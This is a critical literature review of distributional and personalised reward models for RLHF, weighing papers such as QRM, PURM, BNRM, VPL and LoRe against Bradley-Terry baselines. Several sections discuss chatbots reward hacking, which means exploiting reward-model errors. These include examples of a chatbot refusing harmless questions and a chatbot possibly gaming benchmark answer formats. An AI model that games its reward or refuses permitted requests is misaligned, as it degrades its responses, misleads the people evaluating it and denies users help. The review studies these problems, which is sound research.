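A predicted spread adds little if it just rises or falls with the predicted mean. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained mean-variance models on the share of votes for each response, using three datasets of human votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and one of votes from ten reward models. The predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Disagreement might really rise or fall with response quality, so the correlation doesn't prove an error, but the researchers attribute it to the fact that comparison data doesn't set a zero point or unit for the scores.

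To fix this, they add two coarse quality labels for each response, which record whether its value is above a low threshold and above a high one. The shares of people who value the response above each threshold determine the mean and standard deviation of the bell curve. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people value a response above 0 and 50% value it above 1, the curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

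In simulations, this method recovered the true means and standard deviations, while a model trained only on comparisons did not. But the simulated labels were based on random draws from each response's true distribution of values, so they contained information about its spread. For the real datasets, Fang and colleagues derived the labels from the scores of another reward model or a language model judge. One judge's label for a response contains no information about how much people disagree about it. The labels did weaken the correlation between the means and the standard deviations, but the new standard deviations could reflect how hard the judge's labels are to predict. The training data also left out pairs with evenly split votes, which include some of the most contested ones.

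### Comparing whole distributions

AUROC measures only whether a model ranks contested pairs above others. A model could rank them perfectly and still predict spreads that are far too narrow. It could also predict the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives an example in which 20% of people would choose a label but the model predicts 80%, and the variance is 0.16 in both cases. The paper therefore recommends comparing the predicted distribution with the human one as well as checking whether their variances rise together.

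*Diffusion Reward Models* draws many scores from a reward model for each HelpSteer2 response and compares them with the annotators' ratings. The baseline uses the overall distribution of ratings as the prediction for every response. In the table, lower values are better.

| Distance from human ratings | Diffusion model | Same prediction for every response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Wasserstein | 0.80 | 1.03 |
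| Helpfulness, L1 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Correctness, Wasserstein | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Correctness, L1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The Wasserstein distance is how far probability must move on average, in rating points, to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one. The L1 distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each rating, and ranges from 0 to 2. For helpfulness, the diffusion model was better than the baseline on both measures. For correctness, it was better on Wasserstein distance but not on L1 distance. On a third measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, it was better for helpfulness and worse for correctness.

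Part of the remaining distance comes from the small number of annotators. If people split evenly between two ratings, a model that predicts this split perfectly still has an average L1 distance of 0.38 from the ratings of four people. But the same noise affects the baseline, so it doesn't explain why the diffusion model fails to beat the baseline on correctness.

The researchers also checked whether the model predicted several peaks where people disagreed. For helpfulness, it predicted several peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, 56% of those whose ratings were at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The share rose with disagreement, but the model often predicted several peaks even where people nearly agreed. These figures imply that about 53% of responses with several predicted peaks would have ratings at least two points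 apart, compared with 43% of all responses. Using several peaks to detect such wide disagreement would give an AUROC of 0.59. This is similar to Zhang and colleagues' results, although they tested pairs rather than single responses.

Models that predict other graded ratings, such as ratings of offensive text, also understate how much disagreement varies between items. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, the predicted variance rose with the human variance for every model, but the predictions clustered in the middle of the range. They rarely reached zero, even where people agreed almost completely. A developer could use such predictions to choose which items to examine first, but not to estimate how much people disagree about a particular item.

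Another approach is to predict the share of votes for each response in a pair directly, without giving each response a score distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language model judges to predict this share and compared the predictions with ten votes per pair. Training reduced the root-mean-square error of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 34 percentage points to 28. However, rescaling the original model's confidence with a single learned number reduced the error to 29 points, so most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which doesn't require retraining.

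Their results also bear on whether to collect more pairs or more votes per pair. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave better predictions than ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The two runs used different training methods, so the number of votes per pair may not be the only reason. Because few datasets have enough human votes per pair, the researchers used votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they told to play randomly chosen characters. The errors therefore measure how well the judges predict another language model's votes, and the errors for human votes could be larger.

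## Do score distributions help to choose better responses?

Developers mostly use reward models to pick out good responses, so even an imprecise spread is useful if it leads to better picks. One option is to rank responses by the mean of each distribution, in which case the spread can help only by improving the means during training. The other is to rank by a low quantile, which avoids responses that some people would strongly dislike. In the closest comparisons, learning a distribution improves mean-based ranking by at most about two percentage points. Ranking by a low quantile made a larger difference in one small test, but there is little independent evidence that it produces a better chatbot.

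### What RewardBench can measure

Most of these models have a published score on RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher. The main categories are Chat, Chat Hard (where the better response is harder to identify), Safety and Reasoning.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If two models both give the chosen response a mean of 1 and the rejected response a mean of 0, both get the pair right, although one may predict narrow spreads and the other wide ones. RewardBench also treats one response in each pair as correct, even when people disagree. If people split 60–40 over a pair, a model that predicts this split gets the same credit as one that predicts unanimity. RewardBench 2, its successor, requires models to pick the best of four responses, but a model still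 needs only one score per response to do well.

Predicting a spread could still improve the means indirectly. A mean-variance model can account for a surprising choice by widening its score distributions, so contested comparisons may distort its means less.

But learning a spread can also make ranking worse. URM ranked responses better when trained with the loss that removed nearly all of its spread.

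A categorical model's mean scores can contradict the preference it predicts. In the Borda count example, one of the two categorical fits predicted that 60% of people prefer a to b but gave b the higher mean, so a test that ranks responses by their means would record b as the model's choice.

### QRM's lead comes from eight pairs

Dorka compared QRM with ArmoRM and with the Bradley-Terry model that supplies the frozen features for QRM:

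| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| QRM | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |

QRM scores 7.6 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model, but most of this gain doesn't come from predicting distributions. ArmoRM has the same attributes and gating as QRM but no quantiles, so only the 0.4-point gap between them could come from learning a distribution. The 7.6 points may also be an overestimate. The overall scores of QRM and ArmoRM are plain averages of four categories, while the Bradley-Terry model's published total is lower than its average of 84.7 on those categories. That total may include a fifth category, which Dorka leaves out because of known flaws.

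Chat Hard contains 456 pairs, so QRM's lead of 1.7 points in that category amounts to eight pairs. Those eight pairs account for its entire overall lead, because its gains on Chat and Reasoning roughly cancel its loss on Safety. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Changing little besides the loss

PURM allows a cleaner comparison because Sun and colleagues trained it and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same four datasets. PURM scored 84.2 on RewardBench, compared with 82.9 for the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging the scores of five separately trained Bradley-Terry models did slightly better, at 84.8, but took five times as much computation. So PURM gets most of the benefit of an ensemble with much less computation, but its gain doesn't show that representing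 disagreement improves ranking.

These figures aren't comparable with QRM's 91.2. PURM started from a different model and used different data, and its overall score seems to give more weight to categories with more pairs. A plain average of the four categories would be 79.9 for PURM and 78.2 for its Bradley-Terry baseline. On Chat Hard, both models did about as well as guessing, at 50% and 49%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares OPRM, the model that reads a distribution from the digits 1 to 9, with the same 32-billion-parameter model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower with the Bradley-Terry loss across four benchmarks.

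Another test suggests that a better single-score loss could achieve much the same. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to judge role-play dialogues and combined four measures, such as how often the top-scoring response was actually good:

| Model | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
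| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

With a margin, the loss requires a larger gap in score for some pairs of responses than for others. Adding one brought the Bradley-Terry model within 0.2 points of OPRM. Adding labels of good, normal or bad then helped OPRM more than predicting a distribution instead of a single score had.

OPRM does need its whole distribution to rank responses well. Using only the most probable digit instead of the mean lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because many responses then tied. For example, one response might have a 60% probability of scoring 7 and a 40% probability of scoring 8, while another has 60% for 7 and 40% for 6. The most probable digit is 7 for both, but their means are 7.4 and 6.6. The probabilities therefore give a finer score even if nobody disagrees about either response.

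### Accuracy when annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested their models against every annotator's choice, not just the majority's. No model can reach 100% on such a test. If annotators split three to one over a pair, the best possible accuracy on that pair is 75%.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 67.8% |
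| Mean-variance, original DPL loss | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean-variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | 65.9% |

The revised mean-variance model was 0.1 points more accurate than the best Bradley-Terry model on each dataset, which is negligible with 500 test pairs. It therefore provides information about disagreement and appears to rank responses as well as the best Bradley-Terry model, but not better. The categorical model was the best at detecting disagreement on HelpSteer2 but ranked responses worse than any Bradley-Terry model, so a model that detects disagreement well doesn't necessarily rank responses well.

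The original DPL loss did little better than guessing on MultiPref, but this probably isn't a general weakness of the loss. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used it on HH-RLHF, the mean-variance model chose the more helpful response 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a single-score model. Zhang and colleagues' datasets are much smaller and contain many ties, which the original loss ignores.

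### High scores don't always carry over

The OPRM paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its overall averages because some of the benchmark's data is known to have leaked into training sets. The other three tests in that average are RMB and the two halves of PPE, one based on human preferences and the other on tasks with checkable answers. The order of the models changes considerably:

| Model | RewardBench | Average of the other three |
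|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters, single score | 93.8 | 57.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 90.4 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model, 27 billion | 81.7 | 64.3 |
| OPRM, 32 billion | 91.3 | 68.5 |

Among the three models that output single scores, the order is reversed. A lead of half a point on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a model would choose better responses elsewhere. Adding quality labels to the 32-billion-parameter OPRM model lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9 but raised its average on the other tests from 68.5 to 68.9.

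The labels may be more useful for deciding whether a response is good enough at all. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When the models sorted RewardBench responses into bad, normal and good, this error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% for OPRM with quality labels. Some of this improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's standards, because GPT-4o helped to check the correct answers and supplied most of the training labels.

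### Larger gains from sparse factors

The largest improvements over Bradley-Terry baselines come from a model that changes much more than the output. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe a response by a list of factors. Their model, BNRM, calculates the score as

r(a) = Σₖ θₖ(a) × Φₖ

where θₖ(a) is how strongly factor k is present in response a, and Φₖ is the weight of that factor in every response. Both are random quantities that can't be negative, so the score has a distribution too. As in VPL, the loss combines a Bradley-Terry term with a penalty for departing from a prior. Here the prior encourages most factors to be close to zero.

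The researchers trained BNRM from two generations of Google's Gemma models, each with about 2 billion parameters. The table gives the average RewardBench score and includes another baseline, InfoRM, which limits how much information its internal features can carry.

| Gemma generation | Training comparisons | Bradley-Terry | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40,000 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
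| First | 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Second | 40,000 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Second | 400,000 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 |

BNRM's advantage over the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 8 points to 2 as the data and the language model improve. Starting from a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored 93.1, BNRM reached 93.6. The additional training may explain part of that gain.

Duan and colleagues attribute the improvement to sparsity, which discourages the model from relying on superficial features. On a set of pairs where the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.12 for BNRM. The improvement is a good reason to use BNRM, especially with little data, but it doesn't depend on people disagreeing. InfoRM's similar results suggest that restricting the features matters more than BNRM's particular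 distribution.

Liu and colleagues prove that VRM, the variational model that infers objective weights and features of the text, has a true error rate that is, with high probability, at most its training error plus an amount close to √(D / 2N) for a large dataset. Here N is the number of comparisons, and D is the total penalty for departing from the prior. Every comparison adds its own penalty, so D grows with N, and a large dataset doesn't guarantee a tight bound, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does. If the average penalty is 0.5, the added amount stays at about 0.5 however large the dataset is, and the bound is no better than guessing. To bring the added amount down to 0.1, the average penalty would have to fall to 0.02. The inferred quantities would then barely differ between responses, which is close to posterior collapse.

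### Ranking by the 1% quantile

A low quantile can rank responses differently from the mean. In a bell curve, the 1% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose an unsafe answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher 1% quantile, at −0.43 compared with −1.33.

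Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on 187 pairs of responses to adversarial prompts, which try to get a chatbot to give harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. They measured how often each reward model scored the unsafe response higher and, on ordinary prompts, how often it scored the more helpful response higher.

| Model and ranking | Unsafe response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
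|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by the 1% quantile instead of the mean cut the categorical model's error rate by more than half. However, both distributional models did worse than the single-score model when they used the mean, so the fairest baseline is the single-score model's error rate of 25.1%. Compared with that baseline, the mean-variance model using the quantile made 9 fewer errors in 187 pairs, which could be chance. The categorical model made 22 fewer, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the single-score model.

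With only ten possible scores, two responses could often have the same 1% quantile. Ties would make the categorical model look safer, because a tie doesn't count as scoring the unsafe response higher. But if the researchers treated ties the same way on the helpfulness test, frequent ties would have lowered accuracy there, and it stayed at 66.2%.

The conditions favoured low-quantile ranking because the models were trained on the relabelled HH-RLHF data, so they tended to predict a wide distribution for an unsafe but informative answer. The benefit could be smaller with the original labels, since the researchers found that ordinary reward models could already judge responses to harmful requests by their harmlessness.

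A developer who knows which standard each annotator followed could also train two reward models and combine them. A single-score model trained only on harmlessness scored the unsafe response higher in just 3.7% of pairs, but it was useless for judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5%. DPL has the advantage of not needing labels that show which standard each annotator followed. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the low quantiles, so the experiment doesn't show what responses a chatbot would learn to write.

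### Who benefits from caution?

Ranking responses by the low end of their score distributions gives great weight to the people who like a response least. This makes sense for instructions that could cause serious harm, but it can also suppress information that a minority badly needs. In the Pell Grant example, the grant information has a high average value, but its 1% quantile is −1, so a cautious ranking would place a bland alternative worth 0 to everyone above it.

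The Bradley-Terry model makes the same choice because it follows the Borda count. In this example, low-quantile ranking therefore doesn't solve the problem that motivated DPL. It would choose the alternative even if 90% of users needed the information. Low-quantile ranking avoids responses that a minority would dislike, but it can also reject responses that a minority would value.

The 1% quantile also depends on the low tail of the distribution, which the model is least able to learn because few comparisons show how the most dissatisfied 1% of people would judge a response. In a mean-variance model, this quantile comes from the assumed bell shape. In a categorical model, the entropy bonus can put probability on low scores even when nobody dislikes the response.

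### Training a chatbot on a cautious score

Dorka did train a chatbot to avoid low scores. Instead of a single quantile, he used the average of

−e^(−λr)

over a response's predicted scores r. The larger λ is, the more the low scores count. With λ at 5, a response that everyone scores 0.5 gets −0.08. A response that half of people score 0.1 and half score 0.9 gets −0.31, although its mean is also 0.5. This is about what a response would get if everyone scored it 0.235.

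Dorka fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on prompts from HH-RLHF, one with this cautious reward and one with QRM's mean. By the end of training, the cautious copy had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25%, while the two copies had similar means. He concludes that the cautious copy gives fewer very poor responses.

However, QRM supplied both the reward and the measurements, so training a chatbot to raise QRM's low scores should work even if people find the responses no less objectionable. For instance, the chatbot could have learned to exploit errors in the low quantiles. A direct test would be to have several people rate responses from both chatbots and then compare the lowest ratings.

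The two rewards also have different scales. RLHF normally penalizes a chatbot for moving too far from the original, and the same penalty has less effect when the reward varies more. The two copies may therefore have moved different distances from the original, which could explain some of the difference between them.

### PURM's penalty against reward hacking

Sun and colleagues instead wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so its reward keeps rising while its responses get worse. They subtracted 10 times PURM's overlap-based uncertainty from the mean score.

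They trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B, and compared its answers with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of answers, which were presented in random order. The table gives the chatbot's highest win rate with each reward model.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.6% | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five Bradley-Terry models | 47.0% | 896 |
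| Lowest score from the five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM with the uncertainty penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM delayed the decline and reached a win rate 5.6 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model. This is better evidence than Dorka's because the judge was separate from the reward model. But the researchers picked the best point on each curve, so every figure may include some luck. Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as the Bradley-Terry model, which suggests the penalty caused the improvement. A penalty of 50 times the uncertainty prevented the chatbot from learning a stable strategy.

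It is less clear that the penalty worked by avoiding contested responses. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation gave worse results than subtracting the overlap, and the overlap depends heavily on the mean. Suppose all responses have standard deviations of 0.5, and their means follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3. A response with a mean of 0 has an average overlap of 0.32, and one with a mean of 3 has an average overlap of 0.20. After the penalty, their rewards are −3.2 and 1.0, which widens the gap between them from 3 to about 4. The penalty can therefore strengthen the incentive to seek unusually high scores, even when every response has the same spread.

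Sun and colleagues give two examples of reward hacking in which the chatbot trained with the Bradley-Terry model refused harmless questions and the one trained with PURM answered them. Answering was better in these cases, but language model judges also tend to favour answers over refusals when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that, on such pairs in MultiPref, a language model judge favoured the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Some of PURM's higher win rate could be due to this tendency.

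A judge that names one winner has the same limitation as RewardBench. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs with diverging preferences and in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference. A higher win rate therefore doesn't show that fewer people would strongly dislike a chatbot's responses.

### Human judges

Duan and colleagues used BNRM to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model. They then asked both people and a language model to compare its responses to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with the same model's responses before this training.

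| Judge | Trained chatbot wins | Tie | Original wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| First expert | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Second expert | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Each expert judged only 50 pairs. The first expert's 26 wins to 21 could easily be chance, while the second's 25 to 10 is stronger evidence that the training helped. But this comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained with a Bradley-Terry model, so it can't show whether training with BNRM works better.

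The researchers also tested two trained chatbots on eight benchmarks with fixed answers. They reported average gains of about 12 and 7 points over the original models, but the gains calculated from the individual results are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first gain comes from a trivia test, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%, and a reading test, where it rose from 67% to 83%. Training on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught the chatbot that much trivia, so it may have learned to give answers in a form that the test accepts.

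## Do mixture and latent-user models predict individual choices?

Mixture and latent-user models have predicted real people's choices at most a few percentage points better than a Bradley-Terry model, apart from some results that a software bug affected, and they have often done worse. They should have an advantage because they can score the same response differently for different users, while a Bradley-Terry model gives it one score for everyone. Latent-user models do predict choices much better when researchers simulate users with opposite preferences.

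### Simulated users who always disagree

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL, their latent-user model, on two datasets of simulated users. They measured its accuracy on choices left out of training.

In the Pets dataset, the two types of user disagree only about dogs and cats. The other dataset, UltraFeedback-P, starts from about 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these attributes and always picks the response with the higher rating for it. One version has two types of user, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and another version has a type for each of the four attributes.

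| Test | Language model | Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

With two types, the Bradley-Terry model does no better than guessing because of how the researchers selected the pairs. They removed every pair on which the two users agreed or had no clear preference. On each remaining pair, the users pick different responses, so even a perfect single-score model is right for only one of them and gets 50%. DPL has the same limit because its score distributions don't depend on the user. With four types, the researchers removed the pairs on which all four users agreed. A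 single-score model can do somewhat better than 50% on the remaining pairs, since three users may still agree against the fourth.

This selection is a good way to test whether a model uses what it knows about the user, but it exaggerates the practical benefit. With two types, about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs remained, or 6%. If VPL gained nothing on the removed pairs, its 25-point lead would shrink to about 1.6 points across the full dataset.

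Identifying a user's type was also unusually easy, because the two types disagree on every pair and a single answer reveals the type. VPL's Llama-2 encoder reads comparisons from a small fixed pool, so it could succeed by memorising how each type answers 16 questions, without learning anything general about honesty or helpfulness.

A further experiment suggests that VPL identified the user's type nearly every time. When Poddar and colleagues trained on the choices of the honesty user alone, the Bradley-Terry model reached 77.0% accuracy and VPL reached 77.2%. VPL's accuracy with two types was close to this, although the pairs were different. With four types, some of the comparisons given to VPL don't distinguish one type from another, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

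The researchers also reversed some of each user's answers before giving them to VPL at test time. VPL still beat the other models when a quarter were wrong, and it was more robust when given more answers. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information, and VPL did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model.

### A re-test with a stronger baseline

In March 2026, Kim and Kim compared the same methods with SPL, their modified version of VPL, using newer language models. These are the results with Llama-3.2-3B:

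| Test | Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 57.5% | 62.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

VPL's large lead on UltraFeedback-P has disappeared. With four user types, the cause is posterior collapse. Kim and Kim call a number in the user vector active if its mean varies noticeably between users. None of VPL's 1,024 numbers were active at any of the three penalty weights they tried, and the same was true with the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

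With two types, collapse can't be the whole explanation. With the smaller model, 0%, 88% and 14% of the numbers were active at the three penalty weights, but accuracy was 62.0%, 62.4% and 62.3%. A number counts as active if the variance of its means exceeds 0.005, or a standard deviation of only 0.07. An active number could also vary for reasons unrelated to preferences, such as the topics of the comparisons that the encoder read.

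Kim and Kim don't explain why their Bradley-Terry model gets 62% with two types when the original got 50%. A better language model can't be the reason, because no single-score model can exceed 50% if two equally common types disagree on every pair. For a single-score model to reach 62%, at least about a quarter of the test comparisons must be ones that the other type doesn't contradict.

The size of the datasets also suggests that Kim and Kim kept pairs on which the types agree. After removing such pairs, Poddar and colleagues had about 4,000 pairs per user with two types and 7,500 with four. Kim and Kim had 27,818 training comparisons per type in both versions, but removing such pairs would normally leave a different number in each. They also picked the winning and losing responses to each prompt separately for each type, so different types may have judged different pairs. Keeping the pairs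 on which types agree and picking responses separately would both help a single-score model.

They would also make users harder to identify. If two types of user disagree on only a fifth of pairs and the encoder is given two of a user's choices, there is a 64% chance that neither choice distinguishes the types. With eight choices, the chance that none does is still 17%.

The re-test is therefore not an exact replication. It also never set the penalty to zero, whereas Poddar and colleagues did for UltraFeedback-P. But SPL's results show that the data did contain information that VPL could have used. With four types, SPL was 4.5 points more accurate than VPL on the same comparisons, and 5.1 points more accurate with Llama-3.1-8B. With two types, SPL led by only about one point.

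SPL's advantage depends on having enough choices from each user. When the encoder read two to four comparisons instead of up to eight, SPL's accuracy with four types fell to 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for both VPL and the Bradley-Terry model. About 31% of VPL's numbers were active in this test, again without any benefit.

With Llama-3.1-8B, VPL got 75% on Pets, compared with 61% for the Bradley-Terry model, even though VPL had failed the swap test with the same language model. A collapsed vector couldn't produce a 14-point lead, so either the collapse was incomplete or the two results come from different training runs.

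### Mixture models and attribute labels

There is less evidence that mixture models can predict individual choices. MaxMin-RLHF sorted its simulated annotators perfectly, but as with Pets, this shows only that the method can find groups that differ consistently, not that real annotators form such groups.

MiCRo's main tests use attributes such as accuracy and humour in place of individual users. Shen and colleagues report that the full model, including its trained router, matches methods trained with full attribute labels. A model can achieve this result by recognising accuracy and humour in text. Predicting a person's choices also requires knowing how much that person values each attribute, and whether those values stay the same from one choice to the next.

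Adding prototypes improved PAL's accuracy with simulated users, but not on real people's comparisons of Reddit summaries.

### Real users with few choices each

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (June 2025) built a benchmark from two collections of real choices. On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. In PRISM, people from many countries discussed values and controversial subjects with several chatbots and rated the replies.

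The researchers kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language model judges disagreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users with a median of 22. The test sets contain 89 of the Chatbot Arena users and 378 of the PRISM users.

They re-implemented VPL and PAL and compared them with a Bradley-Terry model:

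| Model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |

The Bradley-Terry model won every comparison. The margin of error is about 6 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 points on PRISM, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

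However, the Bradley-Terry model had much more training data. It doesn't need several choices from each user, so the researchers trained it on the unfiltered collections, with about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. The filtered benchmark has 23 training users from Chatbot Arena and 280 from PRISM. The results therefore show that a developer with many anonymous choices and few repeat users may do better to ignore individual differences, but not that information about the user is worthless.

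SynthesizeMe, the researchers' own method, offers a fairer test. It has a language model guess why a user made certain choices, keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices, and writes a short description of the user. Adding these descriptions to the Bradley-Terry model's input, sometimes with examples of the user's choices, changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

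The method helped more when a language model judged responses without training on the dataset. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. Some of this gain may have come from learning what users in these datasets generally like. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the descriptions matched what the same PRISM user had said they wanted from a chatbot, but also that about 47% matched what a randomly chosen user had said.

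### Low-rank models and a formatting bug

Low-rank reward models are a simpler alternative to VPL. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn a small set of reward functions that all users share. Each user has a weight for every function, as in PAL-B, which the paper describes as a special case of its approach.

LoRe had by far the best reported result on PRISM, with 71.0% accuracy compared with 62.5% for a Bradley-Terry model. New users had fewer than four training examples each on average, yet LoRe was as accurate for them as for the users it had trained on.

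A bug in LoRe's released code affected these figures. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the language model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore identify the right answer from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. LoRe's developers told them that the bug had affected the published results. But the bug doesn't fully account for the ranking of the methods, because a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same files could have used the same clue.

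Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison of these methods in April 2026, starting from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The next table shows their results beside the others. The figures from *LoRe* and from Lee and colleagues are averages of the accuracy for users in the training data and the accuracy for new users. Within these, the figures for Reddit summaries are based on 150 training choices per user. The figures from *SynthesizeMe!* are for its 3-billion-parameter models.

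| Data | Tested in | Bradley-Terry | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | *LoRe* | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | *SynthesizeMe!* | 61.7% | 58.3% | 56.8% | – |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries | *LoRe* | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| Reddit summaries | Lee and colleagues | 60.9% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 61.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | *SynthesizeMe!* | 69.0% | 56.7% | 60.6% | – |

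VPL is less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model in every row. In one other test by Bose and colleagues, which used only 100 training choices from each person who compared Reddit summaries, VPL reached 62.9%, against 60.0% for the Bradley-Terry model. They also found that giving VPL more of a new user's choices hardly changed its user vectors, as one would expect if the vectors had partly collapsed.

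Lee and colleagues' own model, VRF, did best in their comparison, scoring 61.8% on PRISM and 62.9% on Reddit summaries, 1.7 and 2.0 points above the Bradley-Terry model. Like LoRe, VRF gives each user a weight for every shared reward function, but it derives the weights from a normal distribution that an encoder infers from the user's choices.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the reward functions disagree. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two functions, and one scores a response 3 points above the alternative while the other scores it 1 point below. The average gap is 1, so PAL would predict a 73% chance that the user picks that response. A mixture of two groups would predict 61%, and VRF's formula gives 65%.

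Much of VRF's advantage seems to depend on such details. When Lee and colleagues replaced this formula with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the single-score model. The same happened when they removed a term that keeps the reward functions distinct. For new PRISM users, VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when each model was given only one of the user's choices. One choice reveals little about a person, so part of VRF's lead may come from better default predictions.

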